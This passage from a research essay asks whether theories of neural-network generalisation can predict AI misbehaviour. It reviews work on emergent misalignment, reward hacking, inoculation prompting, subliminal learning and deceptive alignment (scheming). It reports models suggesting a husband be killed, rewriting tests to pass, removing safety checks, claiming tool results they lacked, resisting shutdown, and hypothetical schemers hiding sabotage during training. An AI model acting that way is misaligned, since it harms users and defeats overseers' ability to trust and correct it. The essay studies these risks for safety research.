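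Before counting the risk of disaster, each of two developers gains 5 more by hurrying than by working carefully, whatever the other does. If hurrying adds 10 percentage points to the probability of disaster, the developer's expected loss from the added risk is 10, so neither should hurry. But if both wrongly believe that it adds only 1 point, they will race, and a theory that corrected them would end the race. If it really adds 4 points, each developer that hurries gains 5 and adds an expected loss of 4 to both. Both then hurry even if they understand the danger perfectly, and each can expect to lose 3 overall, although each would gain 5 if both were careful. To stop, they would need an agreement and a way to check that the other was keeping it. A theory could help with the checking if it identified something that inspectors could measure.

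Narayanan and Kapoor expect less of a race between countries to deploy unsafe AI, because the accidents would mostly harm the country that deployed it, as with nuclear power. They leave military AI out of their analysis, but RAND describes national competition as five related races, including one to develop artificial general intelligence and one to gain military power from AI.

In military uses, a better understanding of deep learning could increase the danger. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence without misuse or accident. For example, if one country had an AI system that could find another's missile submarines, the second country might fear a surprise attack and prepare to strike first. The second country would have more reason to be afraid if a theory showed that the system worked.

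## Whether training carries over to new situations as intended

Anyone who relies on an AI system in an untested situation assumes that its training will carry over. Researchers can test this assumption on a small scale by training a model on a narrow set of examples and observing how it behaves in other situations. Models trained on examples of bad behaviour have often behaved badly in a much wider range of situations, and good behaviour has sometimes spread in the same way. The dispute about theory also depends on whether anyone could have predicted these results.

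### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to play it. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the networks still handled the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

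Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same rewards, so the rewards did not favour learning one over the other.

The failure is easy to miss in the scores. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repetition with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps, in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even an agent that cannot see the coin will often bump into it on the way. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

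More varied training helped a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more reliably when it was randomly placed in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in another repetition of the experiment, spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A maze game needed more variety, because agents that had learned to find cheese near the upper right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

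Safety researchers had predicted this kind of failure, and Evan Hubinger had already proposed one of the maze experiments. Langosco and colleagues also expected agents to prefer goals that are easier to learn, which is a form of simplicity bias. But this reasoning isn't enough to predict which goal an agent will learn. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, and nobody had a theory that could predict that colour would matter more than shape.

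### From insecure code to unrelated misconduct

The CoinRun agent made its mistake in the game it had trained on. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model's bad behaviour could also spread to subjects its fine-tuning had not covered. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. In an example from Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026), a user said she had had enough of her husband and asked what to do, and the model suggested having him killed.

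Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They ran a control experiment with the same vulnerable code, but had the user ask for the flaws as material for a security course. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the broad misalignment then largely disappeared. The insecure code therefore can't be the whole cause. As the commentary *emergent misalignment and emergent alignment* points out, an assistant appears malicious when it adds flaws nobody asked for and doesn't mention them, but not when it supplies them for a lesson.

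In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to eight further subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions in each subject and used GPT-4o to write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When good and bad data were mixed, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers or three quarters of the code answers were bad.

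Wang and colleagues also saw the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training, so it isn't only a loss of safety training. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect, even though it gave the model no bad answers to copy.

The exact rates are less informative than comparisons within a study. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes earlier work in which the measured rate shifted substantially when researchers rescored the same answers with a different judge or threshold. Wang and colleagues used a stricter judge than Betley and colleagues, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. The effect has appeared in models of many families and sizes.

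### Explanations after the fact

According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. When their study appeared in Nature in January 2026, Nature Asia (2026) wrote in a summary that it was still unclear how the behaviour spreads.

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning brings out a character the model could already imitate. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment, which they call the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

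A simplified calculation shows why the security-course control would matter on this account. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99.9% probability to the assistant being a helpful expert and 0.1% to its being a malicious one. Suppose also that a helpful expert slips a hidden flaw into 2% of answers and a malicious one into 50%. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 25, so three of them raise its probability from 0.1% to about 94%. If the user asks for the flaws, both characters would supply them equally often, so the probability doesn't change.

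Real fine-tuning departs a lot from the calculation. After training on thousands of flawed answers, the model in the original study still answered 80% of unrelated questions acceptably. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased the broad misalignment. This fits the calculation, because bad answers about both medicine and finance are better evidence of a bad character than bad answers about medicine alone.

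The same paper identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that are involved in fine-tuning on any of four unrelated kinds of bad data. These directions exist before fine-tuning. Blocking activity in them during fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding such activity to a model without this fine-tuning produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found persona features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text related to the features that caused misalignment, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

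Li and colleagues dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data. The further a prompt was from that data, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they show no overall tendency to agree or disagree.) Models instructed to act as an evil character did not show this pattern.

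The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions with the same content, and did the reverse for insecure code. Across the models and data sets tested, changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. In one model, training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions, but training on insecure code shifted it in an unrelated direction. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

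These results count against a complete change of character, and against a single direction of misalignment shared by every data set. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which fine-tuning strengthens several bad characters and questions that resemble the training data are more likely to bring one out. Wang and colleagues also found that different data sets activated different mixtures of toxic and sarcastic features.

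Simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler rules, offers a more general explanation. Li and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. "Give bad answers" may be a simpler rule than "give bad answers about medicine and good ones about everything else". Nobody had used this bias to predict emergent misalignment, though, and one could as easily have used it to predict that the model would just learn to write worse code.

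### Cheating that spreads

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but they can teach misconduct by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a way to get a high score without doing the task, for example by rewriting the tests that check its code. Researchers call this reward hacking. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks this way went on to misbehave more widely.

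OpenAI's experiment had a milder result. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on programming tasks scored by a program that failed to notice altered tests. By the end of training, the model tried to cheat about 80% of the time, while a copy trained with stricter scoring almost never did. Neither model showed any misalignment on the test that had revealed it in the models trained on insecure code. But the cheating model more often claimed to have answers it could only have obtained with tools it lacked, and more often removed safety checks that slowed down its work.

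The difference may partly be one of definition, because OpenAI's main test counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers. A developer relying on that test alone would still have missed the change. No theory predicted which kinds of misconduct would follow from cheating.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training to show the bad behaviour, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the method reduced the misalignment that spread from reward hacking by 75–90% in Anthropic's production training. The method resembles the security-course control, because cheating on request is weak evidence of a model's character.

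Two papers that introduced the method in October 2025 have the same main title. One of them, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), with the subtitle "Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment", includes a simple mathematical model. Write T(M, C) for how strongly a model M shows a trait in a context C. Training with a given scoring method pushes the trait towards some level T*. If an added instruction already raises the bad trait to T* before training begins, training has no reason to strengthen it further:

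T(original model, with the instruction) ≥ T*

For example, suppose the original model cheats on 5% of tasks and the scoring rewards cheating on 80%. An instruction that immediately raises the rate to 80% leaves no further increase for training to produce, while one that raises it to 30% leaves 50 percentage points. The instruction also has to avoid bringing out good traits, or training will fail to teach those as well.

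Developers can check this theory's prediction with little effort, because they can try many instructions on the original model without training it. In the paper's experiments, instructions that drew out more bad behaviour before training did tend to leave less of it afterwards. This is one of the few cases in which even a rough theory has usefully predicted how behaviour will generalise.

Inoculation gives incomplete protection. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) reports that inoculated models still gave misaligned answers, though very rarely. Rare failures matter at scale, and Qureshi quotes the alignment researcher Owain Evans on what a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously misaligned behaviour would mean with a billion monthly users. The 2025 paper also reports that inoculating a model against speaking Spanish changed how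 well it learned to write in capital letters, for unclear reasons. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites a finding that fixed training instructions can make both good and bad traits depend on features of the prompt.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a "student" model on those sequences, the student acquired the same trait. They call this effect subliminal learning. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student in this way, and the effect occurred with computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

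The student has to start from the same model as the teacher, or a very similar one. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. It covers a single small step of gradient descent.

Suppose the teacher takes one small step, Δ_T, which strengthens the trait by lowering some loss. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about JΔ_T, where J lists how sensitive the output is to each parameter. The student starts with the same parameters and takes one small step to imitate the teacher's output on that input. If the imitation loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is α, the student's step is

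Δ_S = α Jᵀ J Δ_T

Multiplying the two steps together, parameter by parameter, and adding up the results gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = α |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step. The teacher's step was in the direction that reduces its loss fastest, so the student's step also lowers that loss or, to a close approximation, leaves it unchanged. This holds for any input, including a request for random numbers.

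For example, suppose a teacher and a student are copies of a model with two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. The model's fondness for pandas is a + b, and the number it writes is a + 2b. Training raises both of the teacher's parameters to 0.1, so the teacher writes 0.3. The student trains only on that number. With a learning rate of 0.1, its first step raises a by 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.03 and b by 0.1 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.06. The student's fondness for pandas rises to 0.09, although no pandas appeared in its training data.

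Now suppose the student is a different model whose output is a − 2b. The same training raises a by 0.03 but lowers b by 0.06, so the student's fondness for pandas falls to −0.03. When the teacher and student don't share a starting point, J differs between them, and the trait is not guaranteed to move in the same direction.

The theorem explains how transfer is possible but doesn't estimate how large it will be after thousands of training steps. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that the strength of the effect varies greatly between animals, and that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as apparently brittle, but its experiments with 30 traits found consistent groups of related traits that transferred together, which the theorem alone would not have identified.

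### Good conduct can spread too

Misaligned models can also recover with little training. Wang and colleagues took the model they had fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it on just 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training the misaligned model instead on the same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%. After a longer run, however, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

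*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such recoveries. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues used different models and data, so their result may stand, but an irrelevant feature such as length can make good behaviour appear to generalise.

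Training on good examples may work better when it starts earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* tested the idea that language models learn expectations about AI from what people write about it. It pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and extra documents about misaligned AI raised them. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. Researchers had proposed the idea before this test, so the result counts as a successful prediction, but only of the direction of the change.

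The best methods from Anthropic's automated researchers improved scores on benchmarks the researchers had never seen, which is further evidence that developers can make good conduct generalise. But training for a good trait can have bad side effects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that models trained to be more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice.

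### Forecasts made before training

Liu and colleagues wanted to predict such side effects. They trained models on one value at a time from Anthropic's constitution for its models, and measured how this changed the models' support for 66 values in situations where two values conflict. They scored a rise in support as the share of the gap to 100% that had closed, the same measure as in the study of Anthropic's automated researchers. If a model supported kindness in 60% of conflicts before training on honesty and in 80% afterwards, the effect would be 50%. They scored a fall as the share of the original support lost.

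They then tried to predict these effects from the original models. Predictions made by comparing written descriptions of the values had almost no relation to the outcomes, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Comparing the models' internal activity as they acted for or against each value raised the correlation to 0.45. The best possible score for a method of this type was 0.89. A developer who reads a list of values therefore has little idea which will rise or fall together in training, and the best method still misses much of the pattern.

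*From Data to Behavior* (2026) forecasts how often a model will show a hidden preference after fine-tuning. In one test, the predicted rate for a fondness for pandas was 23.2% and the actual rate was 63.4%. The forecast was much too low, but it was useful as a warning that something would change, whereas searching the data for keywords or related meanings had predicted 0%. For one model, the forecast took 449 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 for the fine-tuning itself.

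It is easier to predict where misalignment will appear than whether it will appear at all. Li and colleagues' distances come from the original model, so a developer could calculate them before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards. But Li and colleagues' main measure uses only the questions in the training data. Training on correct answers to the same questions would give the same distances and, judging by the earlier control experiments, no broad misalignment. Li and colleagues' correlation also looks stronger because they averaged scores over up to 20 prompts at a time and reported each network's best-performing layer.

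*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of whether the effects of training can be predicted in advance. The researchers built an automated search for small sets of training data that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in ways someone reading the data wouldn't expect. One set contains everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. The search produced 6,575 data sets of about 150 examples each, covering eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, recommending self-harm and writing as if it were the 19th century.

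Ye and colleagues found all of these data sets using one small model of 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the sets also had their effect on all five of the other models they tried. These side effects therefore depend largely on the data, unlike those of subliminal learning, which depend on a shared starting model, so it is reasonable to look for a theory that predicts them from the data. The least predictable effects transferred least often, since only 53% of the data sets that fooled all three automated judges worked on every model.

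They then asked machine learning researchers to read data sets from the collection and guess which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check made 168 guesses about 64 data sets. Most of the data sets turned out to cause several of the behaviours, so Ye and colleagues accepted any behaviour that a data set really caused. A frontier language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made predictions for the same data sets:

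| Forecaster | Named the behaviour the search aimed for | Named any behaviour the data caused |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 50% |
| Always answering "resists shutdown" | 12.5% | About 67% |
| Machine learning researchers | 21% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 86% |

The second row is calculated from Ye and colleagues' figures. About 67% of these data sets made a model more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who always answered "more likely", without reading any data, would have slightly outscored the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol also gave this answer in most cases where it missed the intended behaviour, so its 57% in the stricter column is better evidence of skill than its 86%.

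The search favoured data that would surprise a reader, so the comparison is hard on the human experts, who might do better on ordinary data. The effects were also often modest, and some didn't reappear when Ye and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning. But surprises also happen in real products. Ye and colleagues describe how Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on business-skill data that had looked unrelated to honesty but turned out, after deployment, to have made the model more dishonest.

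GPT-5.6 Sol made its predictions without any theory of generalisation that anybody has written down. If language models become reliable at such predictions, developers could use them to screen training data without waiting for a theory, much as doctors prescribe metformin without knowing exactly how it works. Developers would still need to know when to trust the predictions. Ye and colleagues found that larger models were not always better at the task, and a model's record on 150 examples may not carry over to the far larger data sets companies use.

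A more decisive test would use data from ordinary development, including datasets that cause no side effects. Before training, each forecaster would predict how often the model will show each behaviour on a long list, and add any others they expect. Judges would then check the forecasts against the trained model's behaviour and compare their accuracy with that of a baseline that always predicts the most common effects. If forecasts based on a theory beat both the baseline and the best language model on unfamiliar kinds of data, that would show the theory is useful for safety. If a language model did just as well without a theory, that would strengthen the case for relying on engineering practice. If every forecaster failed, developers would have to keep looking for side effects after training, and would find only those they thought to test for.

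## Whether theory can say how likely a deceptive system is

A test shows how a model will behave elsewhere only if the model doesn't treat the test differently from other situations. But a model might behave well in training because it expects this to serve some other aim later. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, calls this deceptive alignment, and Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls such a model a schemer.

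Hubinger borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a huge company and must choose someone to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help. Others only want to please the child, so they may hide bad news. A third group, the schemers, want the company for their own purposes and will do excellent work until they control it. During a trial period, the child can't tell the schemers from the sincere candidates by their work.

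A schemer and an honest model could give the same answers throughout training. Which one training produces would then depend on its inductive bias, not on the training data. Both sides of the dispute over how likely schemers are therefore argue directly from theories of generalisation.

Their estimates differ widely. Hubinger thinks deception is the default outcome. Carlsmith estimates about 25% for a model that is somewhat more capable than people, pursues goals coherently and understands that it is in training. Wheaton puts the figure below 1% in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, suggest 0.1% or less. In *A Dialogue on Deceptive Alignment Risks* (2024), a fictional debate, the sceptic says 0.1–1% and the advocate says 40%. These are personal judgements about systems that nobody has built, and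 they don't all rest on the same assumptions.

### The counting argument

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in each training episode (one attempt at a task). To do well, an honest model has to want coins in that episode, or something that nearly always coincides with them, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term aim, such as making paperclips, staples or happiness. Any of these aims gives the schemer a reason to collect coins now, if it realises that developers will change a model that performs badly. Far more aims therefore lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so a model with a randomly chosen aim that did well in training would almost certainly be a schemer.

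Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts that it works as it stands. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, yet people build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. Suppose that for every aim that wouldn't make a model scheme, there were 2¹⁰⁰ that would. If each training step could rule out half the remaining possibilities, 100 steps would cancel that advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million. However, a step on which an honest model and a scheming one give the same answer rules out neither, so something in training would have to favour the honest model.

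Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. In this version, a model could become a schemer in so many ways that people should take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits this version is unprincipled and informal.

### The same argument applied to ordinary learning

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. An image classifier with ten classes could label 10,000 new photographs in 10^10,000 ways, and nearly all of these labellings get between 9% and 11% of the photographs right. If every labelling were equally likely, the classifier would almost certainly do no better than guessing. But the Inception network in the random-label experiments got 85.75% of CIFAR10's 10,000 test images right, and fewer than one labelling in 10^6,800 does that well.

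Belrose and Pope's own example is addition. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and researchers trained a network on 992 of them. The number of functions that fit those 992 examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions fail on the remaining pairs, but the network still generalised.

An experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, cited by Belrose and Pope, shows that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new cases. The researchers deliberately trained networks to fail in this way. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new cases, where guessing scores 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5% on new cases, although many bad solutions lay close by in parameter space.

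Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a random straight line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how one draws it:

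- If one picks its two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3.
- If one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the probability is 1/2.
- If one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

Counting the aims a trained system could have doesn't show how likely a deceptive system is. That probability also depends on how likely training is to produce each aim.

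A commenter objected that almost any reasonable way of dividing up the possibilities gives friendly aims a tiny share. The post's author replied that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection can easily favour legs. The author still treats counting arguments as some evidence, though weaker evidence the less they resemble how developers train systems. That seems fairer than the "no evidence" in Belrose and Pope's title.

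### Simple aims and Occam's razor

Defenders of the counting argument reply that Belrose and Pope count functions when they should count parameter settings. Training adjusts parameters, and more parameter settings produce a simple function than a complex one. Most of the settings that fit the training data could easily generalise, even if most of the functions that fit it do not. If so, the failure of a count over functions doesn't refute a count over parameter settings.

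A preference for short descriptions can rule out a network that memorises without ruling out one that schemes. A memorising network has to store its training answers, so its description grows with the amount of data. A schemer doesn't need to store them, because it works out what the developers want and does it.

For the same reason, Belrose and Pope's parody of the simplicity argument is weaker than their parody of the counting argument. They argue that a network that overfits would seem simpler than one that generalises, because it could do something trivial outside the training set, such as always giving the same answer. But it would still have to store the answers for the training set.

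Discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book revived the dispute. According to the book's online supplement, an AI would pursue something other than what its developers trained it to pursue because there are many ways to perform well in training. In comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, a reviewer objected that the same argument would rule out image classifiers and helpful assistants. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels was enough to make agents pursue the coin, although astronomically many stranger aims also fit those levels. The stranger aims are more complicated, so Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, counts against them.

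Steven Byrnes, another commenter, answered that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A specification that leaves the aim blank is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness", and whatever random bits fill the blank become the aim. He also thought CoinRun was a poor guide, because its agents are far too limited to scheme. Someone else argued that even among the simple solutions, those that generalise in unwanted ways vastly outnumber the rest. The reviewer asked why this argument wouldn't rule out image classifiers too, but agreed that the simplest solution need not be the one developers want.

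A simplified calculation combines the two ideas. Suppose that specifying the intended aim takes G bits. Suppose also that scheming needs m bits of extra machinery for long-term planning and deceit, but works with a share f of all possible aims. If each extra bit halves the number of parameter settings, then

odds of a schemer against an honest model = f × 2^(G − m)

With f = 1/2, G = 30 and m = 10, the odds are about 524,000 to 1 in favour of a schemer. Raising m to 40 makes them 2,048 to 1 against. Byrnes would set m near zero, because he assumes that any powerful system can already plan and deceive. The share f depends on whether playing along would serve a model's aim. Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt that it would, including that training might keep changing the aim anyway and that the model might never gain enough power to benefit.

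### How much simpler is a schemer?

Hubinger describes a model as having an understanding of the world, a procedure for making plans, and an aim. He assumes that every capable model needs much the same understanding and planning procedure, so models differ mainly in their aims. An honest model has to encode what its developers want, which may be complicated, whereas a deceptive model can have the simplest long-term aim available. Hubinger concludes that training will eventually favour deceptive models as developers ask for more complicated behaviour.

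Carlsmith thinks scheming saves very few parameters, because even a schemer has to understand what the developers want in order to imitate it. An honest model can therefore pursue a concept it already has, and needs extra parameters only to point to it. A model with 2⁵⁰ concepts can give each one a 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, pointing to the right concept takes 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

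Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on why simplicity matters. If a simpler aim helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, freeing 50 will hardly affect performance. But if training tends to find solutions in proportion to the volume of parameter space they occupy, a 50-bit advantage makes one solution about 10¹⁵ times as likely as another. Carlsmith distinguishes these two roles for simplicity and finds the first more convincing. The evidence that volume explains part of deep learning's simplicity bias suggests that the second also matters.

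A strong bias towards simple aims leads to some odd predictions. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term aim, training would tend to produce a model with that aim, even if the training was all about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this. Such a bias could also remove a motive for scheming, because a model gains less by cooperating with training to protect its aim if training will keep simplifying that aim anyway.

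### Extra reasoning takes time

The main theoretical argument against scheming is that it takes more work. A schemer has to reason that good behaviour will serve its long-term aim, and keep checking whether it can safely stop. If it sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it also has to hide the sabotage.

Carlsmith imagines a network that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If a deceptive system needs ten steps to decide to play along, that reasoning takes up 0.1% of the network's steps. He estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a million parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001%. The share of steps used by the extra reasoning would therefore be a thousand times the share of parameters that a simpler aim could save. He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

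These percentages measure different resources, and a network might have room for more steps but not for more parameters. A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers also performs far more steps, so ten extra ones would be a much smaller share of its total.

Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doubts that this will stop training from producing them. Developers build large models because extra computation improves performance. In the double-descent curves he cites, the smallest network that fits its training data generalises worst. He concludes that simple algorithms suit real data better than fast ones do, so training that favours speed will produce less capable models.

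The double-descent evidence is hard to interpret because Hubinger treats a network with few parameters as fast, while Carlsmith treats an algorithm that needs few parameters as simple. By Carlsmith's measure, the same curve could be evidence against a bias towards simplicity.

Developers might be able to make scheming a greater disadvantage for a model. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure during training, and Hubinger suggests favouring models that use as little computation as possible on each input, for example by keeping their written reasoning short.

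### Which results bear on the question

Generalisation bounds can't distinguish between the two kinds of model. A schemer that answers correctly to avoid detection will also answer correctly on new cases from the same source, as long as it sees no opportunity to do otherwise. It would therefore have a small generalisation gap and could satisfy even a tight bound.

Description length is more relevant but too imprecise. Changing the programming language can alter it by tens of thousands of bits, far more than the 50 bits Carlsmith allows for pointing to a concept.

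Research on the volume of parameter space that each solution occupies addresses the right question, which is how often training finds one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. But volume doesn't fully predict which solution gradient descent will find, and the "guess and check" experiments compared networks by accuracy, which would be the same for a deceptive model and an honest one.

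Belrose and Pope cite evidence that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. This is a reasonable argument against scheming, but language models already respond to small changes in wording. For example, when someone adds the word "not" to a sentence, the meaning of its translation has to change.

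The order in which a network learns may also matter. Hubinger describes how a model that wants coins in the current episode could become a schemer if training made it want coins forever. Carlsmith objects that gradient descent works in small steps, each of which has to improve performance, and wanting coins for slightly longer may not improve it. He also expects early training to push a model towards aims close to the intended one before it understands enough to scheme.

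The evidence on whether early training has lasting effects is mixed. Hubinger cites a study in which copies of one language model, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalised very differently. He also cites small networks that at first seemed to learn nothing useful about arithmetic but eventually learned the exact method. Exact theories of the order in which networks learn things mainly cover linear networks, which can't make plans.

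Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have definite aims to count. They regard an aim as a summary of behaviour. In their example, a hospital program generates many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the program generated more plans, it would find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. It wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital into cancelling surgery. The example shows that a system can search for high scores without coherently pursuing an aim in the outside world, but it doesn't rule out training producing a system that does pursue one. None of the theories of generalisation defines an aim precisely enough to settle the question.

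### Measuring the bias

Hubinger describes how strongly training favours a schemer over an honest model as a number of bits "underwater". At 10 bits, a schemer would be about 1,000 times as likely, and he thinks a fairly simple remedy might be enough. At 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training completely. He doesn't know which figure is closer.

Singular learning theory may offer a way to estimate how likely a deceptive system is. If two solutions fit the data equally well, its free energy formula implies that a difference of 1 in the learning coefficient λ changes their relative probability by a factor of n, the number of training examples. With a billion examples, that is about 30 bits. Researchers could construct an honest model and a deceptive one that behave the same in training, then compare their values of λ. But the result would apply to a Bayesian learner, and gradient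 descent might behave differently.

A more direct experiment would measure how training weighs simplicity against speed. Researchers could train many small networks on a task that two rules solve equally well, one using twenty stored facts and a single step, the other using one fact and four steps. They could then vary the number of facts and steps until half the training runs produced each rule. If an extra step reduced a rule's chance of being learned as much as many extra facts did, and this remained true in larger networks, that would be a reason to lower Carlsmith's 25%. If larger networks increasingly learned the rule with more steps, the estimate should rise. Hubinger's argument predicts that networks will learn the rule with more steps more often as the other rule requires more facts, so the experiment could also provide evidence against his view.

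## Whether testing and looking inside can stand in for a theory

A developer without a theory can still run a model many times and count its failures. This works well for fairly common failures in familiar situations. Studying the network's internal parts might also show what it would do in rare or unfamiliar situations, but researchers disagree about how much of a network anyone can understand.

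### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability that it passes N trials in a row is (1 − p)^N. If this comes to less than 5%, a clean record would take unusual luck, so testers can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

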